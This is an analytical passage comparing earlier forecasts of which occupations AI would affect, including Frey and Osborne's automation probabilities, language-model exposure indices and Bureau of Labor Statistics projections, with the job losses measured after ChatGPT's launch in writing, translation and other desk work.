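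People using ChatGPT despite the restrictions would bias this comparison in the opposite direction. The restricted countries include China, where scientists were using ChatGPT more than their colleagues elsewhere. The comparison is based on official availability, and the difference in actual use may have been small or even negative. The increase in pushes is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT made programmers more productive.

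### From GPT-3.5 to the systems of 2026

Most of these estimates describe the effect of GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 added for paying users from March 2023. Frank and colleagues cite measurements of the longest tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate. The length of these tasks has doubled roughly every seven months on average since 2019, but about every three months since 2024, or sixteenfold in a year.

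Losses measured in 2023 are better evidence about the present than findings of no effect. A client who stopped ordering blog posts because GPT-3.5 wrote them well enough has little reason to start again now that the tool has improved. New uses for cheap text might bring in other orders, but the early falls in writing and translation are a reasonable minimum for how much of that work AI can take over. Findings that ChatGPT left software work or difficult questions untouched in 2023 are almost no evidence about systems that can complete a day's programming, because ChatGPT did that work badly at the time.

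Some findings may reverse. If Italian beginners did better without ChatGPT because its code was often wrong, a system that runs and corrects its own code would hold them back much less.

Researchers can't repeat the launch experiment with newer systems because there is no longer a large group without access, and firms expect a better model every few months. AI also now does part of the work in some of the 2023 control groups, such as video editing. If employers hold back hiring because they expect better AI, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, release dates are an even less reliable marker of when its effects begin. However, in a randomised experiment that Frank and colleagues cite, employers who saw proof of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans. To measure the effects of current systems, researchers will need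 records that link each firm's actual use of AI to its hiring, or events that still reach some places before others.

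## How well did earlier forecasts predict these effects?

Researchers were forecasting which jobs AI would affect long before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and the launch was the first large test of those forecasts for desk work. Two widely used exposure scores came out in March 2023, when almost no studies of the launch existed. The researchers who built them knew what the chatbot could do, a large advantage over earlier forecasters, but they didn't know how clients and employers would respond.

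A forecast can be right about the direction of a change, or about which occupations it reaches first, and still be wrong about its size or timing.

### Forecasts made before the launch

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, put about 47% of American employment at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 0.7. They used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and abilities of each occupation, and proceeded in three steps:

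1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation received a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.
2. For every occupation, they took nine O\*NET measures of things that engineers still found hard to automate: handling objects in awkward spaces, creativity and social intelligence.
3. They trained a statistical classifier to predict the 70 labels from the nine measures, then used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability.

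The classifier's estimates sometimes contradicted the labels it was trained on. Frey and Osborne had labelled waiters as safe from automation and surveyors as automatable, but the classifier gave waiters a 0.94 probability of automation and surveyors 0.38. Its estimates also varied widely among writing occupations. Technical writers, whom Frey and Osborne had labelled automatable, came out at 0.89 and proofreaders at 0.84, while writers and authors came out at 0.038, the same as veterinarians, and editors at 0.055.

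Frey and Osborne expected creative work to resist automation because a programmer would have to define a valuable idea clearly enough for a machine to use the definition. Language models instead learned from huge numbers of human examples and from people's ratings of their answers, so nobody had to write such a definition.

A second approach starts from what AI can do. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, describe an index they had published in 2021. They listed ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and playing strategy games, and 52 human abilities from O\*NET, such as oral expression and keeping a steady hand. Survey respondents rated how closely each application related to each ability, and adding up an ability's ten ratings gives its exposure to AI. An occupation's score is the average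 exposure of its abilities, with more weight on the abilities the job uses most:

$$\text{Score}_k = \frac{\sum_j A_j L_{jk} I_{jk}}{\sum_j L_{jk} I_{jk}}$$

*A* is the exposure of ability *j*, and *L* and *I* are the prevalence and importance of that ability in occupation *k*. Suppose there were only two abilities, writing with an exposure of 0.9 and steady hands with 0.1. If *L* times *I* is 16 for writing and 2 for steady hands in a copywriter's job, the copywriter scores 0.81. A roofer with these two weights swapped scores 0.19.

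*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) compares two other scores from these years with a newer one. In 2018 Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock used a checklist to rate how suitable work activities were for machine learning. Their scores differ little between occupations. Across 750 occupations, the scores range from 2.60 to 3.55, and half lie between 2.84 and 3.12. In 2020 Webb scored occupations by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of work tasks, so an occupation ranks high if inventors have patented ways of doing what its workers do. Webb made separate rankings for software, robots and AI.

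Government statisticians instead projected numbers of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its *Employment Projections* (2022), covering 2021 to 2031, on 8 September 2022, twelve weeks before the launch. The Bureau starts with the size of the labour force, uses it to project the economy's output, divides that output among industries, and works out how many people each occupation will need. The projections cover 832 occupations and 295 industries (Angeles, 2023, *Employment Outlook*).

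The Bureau's projections describe what to expect under stated assumptions, including full employment in the final year, and the Bureau writes that they are "not intended to be a forecast". They allow for kinds of automation that already existed. The Bureau expected cashiers to lose more jobs than any other occupation because of self-checkout, and word processors and typists to shrink the fastest.

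### Two scores from March 2023

After ChatGPT's release, Felten and colleagues recalculated their index using only language modelling, one of its ten AI applications. The new scores correlate almost perfectly with the old ones (0.979), probably because most of the ten applications relate to the same mental abilities, so both versions mainly separate desk work from physical work. The largest changes are at the top. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries led the 2021 list, while telemarketers led the new one, and 14 of the next 19 occupations were kinds of university teacher.

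Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks instead of abilities. They asked whether a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for a task, without loss of quality, and sorted the answers into three classes:

- no exposure;
- direct exposure, where ChatGPT alone would be enough;
- indirect exposure, where someone would first have to build software around the model.

These classes give three summary scores. The lowest counts only directly exposed tasks, the middle one, β, adds indirectly exposed tasks at half weight, and the highest counts both kinds fully. A job with 20 tasks, 5 directly exposed and 6 indirectly exposed, would score 25%, 40% and 55%. On the middle score, about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI, which sells the models they were rating.

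People and GPT-4 both rated the tasks, and they agreed on direct exposure for 80.8% of them. People marked about 15% of tasks as directly exposed and GPT-4 about 14%, so random ratings at those rates would already agree 75% of the time (0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86). The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22, rising to 0.65 when indirect exposure also counted. The raters did not have to know the occupations they were judging, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

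### Six occupations

The table compares these forecasts with what researchers later measured. The measured changes for the first five occupations come from the studies of freelance work by Demirci, Hui, Qiao, Teutloff and their colleagues, and the one in the last row comes from the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne: probability of automation | Felten and colleagues: language-model score (rank among 774) | Eloundou and colleagues: β score | Bureau of Labor Statistics: jobs, 2021–31 | Measured after the launch |
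|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 0.04 | 1.17 (138th) | 82.5% | +6.7% (whole group) | Freelance job posts −20% to −30% |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | 1.44 (54th) | 95.5% (rated by GPT-4) | −4.5% (whole group) | Fewer freelance jobs, measured together with writers |
| Translators | 0.38 | 1.35 (78th) | 82.4% | +20% | Jobs per freelancer −9%; posts for Western European languages −23% |
| Graphic designers | 0.08 | 0.53 (283rd) | – | +6.7% (whole group) | Posts −17% after image generators in one study, no significant change in another |
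| Web developers | 0.21 (with two other jobs) | 0.79 (222nd) | – | +15.4% (whole group) | Between −21% in posts and +6% in jobs per freelancer |
| Customer service staff | 0.55 | 1.08 (163rd) | – | −4.5% (whole group) | Fewer young employees |

The gaps are there because Eloundou and colleagues' ranking lists only the most exposed occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures are for broad groups, except the one for translators. Writers, for example, are grouped with designers, entertainers and athletes. The Bureau estimated that this group had already achieved 4.8 of its 6.7 points of growth by August 2022, as the economy recovered from the pandemic.

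The forecasts also cover whole occupations, while most of the measurements cover only freelancers, so a 25% fall in freelance writing posts doesn't mean a quarter of all writers lost their jobs.

### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

The two sets of 2023 scores don't predict whether an occupation will gain or lose, because a high score is compatible with either. Felten and colleagues give the example of telemarketers, who could use software that follows a call and suggests replies, or could be replaced by a bot that makes the call. Only Frey and Osborne and the Bureau made predictions about direction that the measurements could contradict.

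Frey and Osborne gave writers a 4% chance of being automatable, but writing was one of the first occupations to lose work to a chatbot. This looks like their clearest miss, although the 4% is the probability that machines could do every task in the job, and the category includes novelists and speechwriters as well as advertising copywriters. A chatbot that takes over short commercial texts can remove a lot of freelance work without making the whole occupation automatable. Frey and Osborne's high estimates for proofreaders and technical writers were closer to what happened, since much of the freelance work that disappeared was routine text.

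The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 20% more jobs for translators and interpreters by 2031, but the number has fallen. The American Translators Association quoted the projection in *Why should you consider a career in translation or interpreting?* The Bureau counted about 78,300 jobs in 2023, as the trade publication Slator reported, and 73,900 in 2025, according to its own *Interpreters and Translators*. That is a fall of 5.6%. Steady growth of 20% a decade would have brought a rise of 3.7% over those two years, so the 2025 count was about 9% below that path.

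The two counts come from different editions of the handbook, and changes in method may explain some of the gap. The total also includes interpreters, and the Bureau expects demand for sign-language interpreters to grow. So written translation may have declined by more than 5.6%.

The Bureau now projects growth of 2% for translators and interpreters from 2025 to 2035, with about 6,000 openings a year instead of 9,200. Part of the decline reflects a weaker outlook for all occupations, whose projected growth fell from about 5% to 3%. But projected growth for translators fell further, from nearly four times the average to below it. The Bureau's explanation now mentions AI, which it says makes translators more efficient but cannot replace most of them.

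The Bureau did project a decline for customer service staff and proofreaders, with employment in office and administrative support as a whole falling 4.5%. It gave automation as a main reason for many of the losses in such occupations. The projection was in the right direction, though it was about earlier kinds of office software. The Bureau also projected 15.4% growth in computing and mathematical occupations by 2031, and the slump in hiring young developers in 2024 and 2025 does not yet show whether that projection was wrong.

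### Did they rank occupations correctly?

Frey and Osborne expected automation to reach low-paid work first. They found a strong negative relationship between an occupation's probability of automation and its wages and education. The 2023 scores show the opposite pattern. Felten and colleagues matched 708 occupations to wage data and found higher exposure where pay was higher. In Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings, the middle score averages 6% for jobs that need almost no preparation, 47% for jobs that usually need a bachelor's degree, and 43% for jobs that need a master's or more.

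The launch studies fit the newer ranking better. The clearest losses are in freelance writing and translation, not in cooking or driving. Frey and Osborne gave restaurant cooks a 0.96 probability of automation and lorry drivers 0.79, but they were considering robots and self-driving vehicles as well as software that handles text, so the release of a chatbot could not fully test those estimates.

Within office work, Eloundou and colleagues' human raters did well. Two of the five occupations with the highest β scores were writers and translators, whose freelance work fell most reliably. The other three were survey researchers, public relations specialists and animal scientists. The launch studies offer little evidence on those three, so it is unclear whether the raters were equally right about them.

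Felten and colleagues' index does worse within office work, because the abilities a job requires are a poor guide to what its clients buy. It ranks judges 17th and clergy 46th, both above proofreaders, translators and writers. Judges and clergy depend on language as much as writers do, but their work also requires presence and authority, which the index's 52 abilities don't capture, while writers produce only text, as a language model does.

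Felten and colleagues' scores also put data entry too low, on this evidence. They gave it 0.17, well below film and video editors at 0.66 and sound technicians at 0.34. In Demirci and colleagues' raw counts, however, posts for data entry fell by 21%, while those for audio services and video services each fell by only 7%. Frey and Osborne correctly ranked data entry (0.99) above video editors (0.31). But posts for data entry may have been falling for reasons that predate ChatGPT, since many others had also expected software to take over such work.

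Direct exposure did not correctly predict whether programming or writing would lose more freelance work. Eloundou and colleagues found that going from no need for programming to the highest level was associated with a 64-percentage-point increase in the share of a job's tasks that were directly exposed, compared with 37 points for writing. But writing lost more freelance work than programming in every study that covered both, and Teutloff and colleagues found no significant fall in most programming. The exposure scores may still have accurately measured how much ChatGPT could help. It could speed up much of a programmer's work in early 2023, but a client without programming experience still needed someone to make the result run.

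The scores for machine-learning suitability and patents can be checked only indirectly, by how well they predicted Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. With the other measures held constant, an occupation three-quarters of the way up the suitability ranking had a β score about 8 percentage points higher than one a quarter of the way up. The same step in Webb's AI ranking raised the score by about 4 points, while a similar step towards routine manual work lowered it by 17. Together with pay and several other measures, the older scores accounted for 61 to 73% of the differences in ratings between occupations. Most of this predictive power came from distinguishing physical jobs from others.

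### How much, and how soon?

None of the scores predicts how many jobs will be lost, although readers often treat them as if they did. Eloundou and colleagues' human raters judged 76.5% of translators' tasks directly exposed, meaning a chatbot could at least halve the time each takes. If all tasks take equally long, that would cut the time per order by at least 38%.

As in the brochure example, translators' total hours could still rise or fall, depending on how many more translations clients order at a lower price. Eloundou and colleagues guessed that real time savings would be slightly or significantly smaller than their ratings, so they chose a high threshold.

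Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate has the same weakness, because it considered only what would become technically possible and left out wages, regulation and new kinds of work. Total American employment grew from about 143 million in their data to 158 million in 2021. That growth doesn't refute an estimate of technical possibility, but it shows how little we can infer from such an estimate about the number of jobs.

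Frey and Osborne expected the obstacles they described to last for "the next decade or two". They thought that creative occupations would probably resist automation for decades and noted that chat programs still failed to pass as human in typed conversations, but nine years later a chatbot was writing advertising copy. They were more accurate about physical work, where they expected robots to keep struggling with cluttered surroundings and irregular objects.

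Eloundou and colleagues declined to predict when companies would adopt language models. They expected adoption to depend on trust, regulation, cost and the time needed to reorganise work, all of which suggest delay. The clearest effects on employees did appear only in 2024, but freelancers lost writing jobs within months of ChatGPT's launch. The paper also described one possible path to full automation, in which jobs first become less secure, for example when writers become freelancers. In 2023 writing was the fastest-shrinking freelance market, so writers who lost a staff job would have moved into the market with the most competition.

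### When a study uses the forecast it seems to confirm

In studies of the launch, occupations with high exposure scores lost freelance posts and young workers. This is hard to count as a success for the scores, because many of these studies used them to decide which occupations to call affected.

Liu and colleagues used Felten and colleagues' language-model index to choose their treated group of freelance submarkets, and found that job posts there fell by 20% relative to the rest. The index may identify work that ChatGPT can do, which clients then gave to ChatGPT. Or it may mostly identify desk work, and demand for desk work fell for another reason, such as higher interest rates. The study can't establish both that the index is right and that ChatGPT caused the fall, because each conclusion assumes the other.

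The payroll, wage and unemployment studies of employees also have this problem, because nearly all of them sort occupations by a score. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations rose before the launch, so the second explanation is a serious possibility.

Felten and colleagues published the language-model version of their scores after the launch, but there is little reason to suspect that they adjusted it to fit effects they were already seeing. They changed only the weights, and the new version ranks occupations almost identically to their 2021 index, which they finished before anyone outside OpenAI had used ChatGPT. A study that uses the newer version is in effect testing a forecast from 2021.

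Comparing markets above and below a cut-off also tests very little of their ranking. Liu and colleagues found that the top 85% of submarkets lost posts relative to the bottom 15%, and reordering the submarkets within that 85% would not change the result. Errors in a score can also hide real effects. If ChatGPT reduces posts by 40% in half of a treated group's 100 markets and has no effect in the rest, the average fall is 20%, and a reader can't tell from that average that half the group was misclassified.

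Studies that chose their groups without using an exposure score are better tests of the forecasts. Teutloff and colleagues judged narrow kinds of work directly, and Qiao and colleagues compared specific occupations. Both found that writing and translation lost work, as one would expect from the 2023 scores if exposure meant replacement. However, both teams already knew what chatbots could do when they chose their groups.

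The Stack Overflow studies don't depend on occupational scores. They found that posting fell most where ChatGPT had the most training data, which supports a more specific prediction than occupational scores allow.

### Tests against unemployment and real use

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested which exposure scores predicted the risk of unemployment, using monthly unemployment insurance records by occupation for each US state from 2010 to 2020. None of the scores had been built from such data. Individual scores predicted the risk poorly, but a combination of several explained an additional 18% of the variation across occupations, states and months, beyond what education, skills, season and region explained. They conclude that relying on a single score will misrepresent AI's effect on work.

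The test has two limits. A combination of many scores usually fits past data better than one score because it has more ways to fit, so some of the improvement is expected. The records also end two years before ChatGPT, so they show how scores performed when AI meant image recognition and recommendation software, not whether the 2023 scores predict the effects of a chatbot. The result is still a good reason to distrust an employment study whose conclusion depends on which score it uses.

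Since 2023 researchers have also had records of what people ask AI to do, which don't always match the exposure scores. Eloundou and colleagues' raters judged that every task of web and digital interface designers would be exposed to AI once suitable software existed. Yet web development barely appeared in the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues compared with Upwork posts, partly because their sample missed most specialised coding tools. Overall, the conversations fit the changes in demand fairly well, since categories where people used ChatGPT heavily tended to lose share of posts.

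Records of use can also separate automation from assistance, which a single exposure score mixes together. Eloundou and colleagues cite research in which the occupations most open to automation also tended to be the most open to assistance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data on conversations with Claude distinguish the two, but such records exist only once a tool is in use, too late for a forecast. A student who chose a translation degree in September 2022 could have consulted the Bureau's 20% or Frey and Osborne's 0.38, but could not have learned from either that clients would soon be able to get a usable draft for free.
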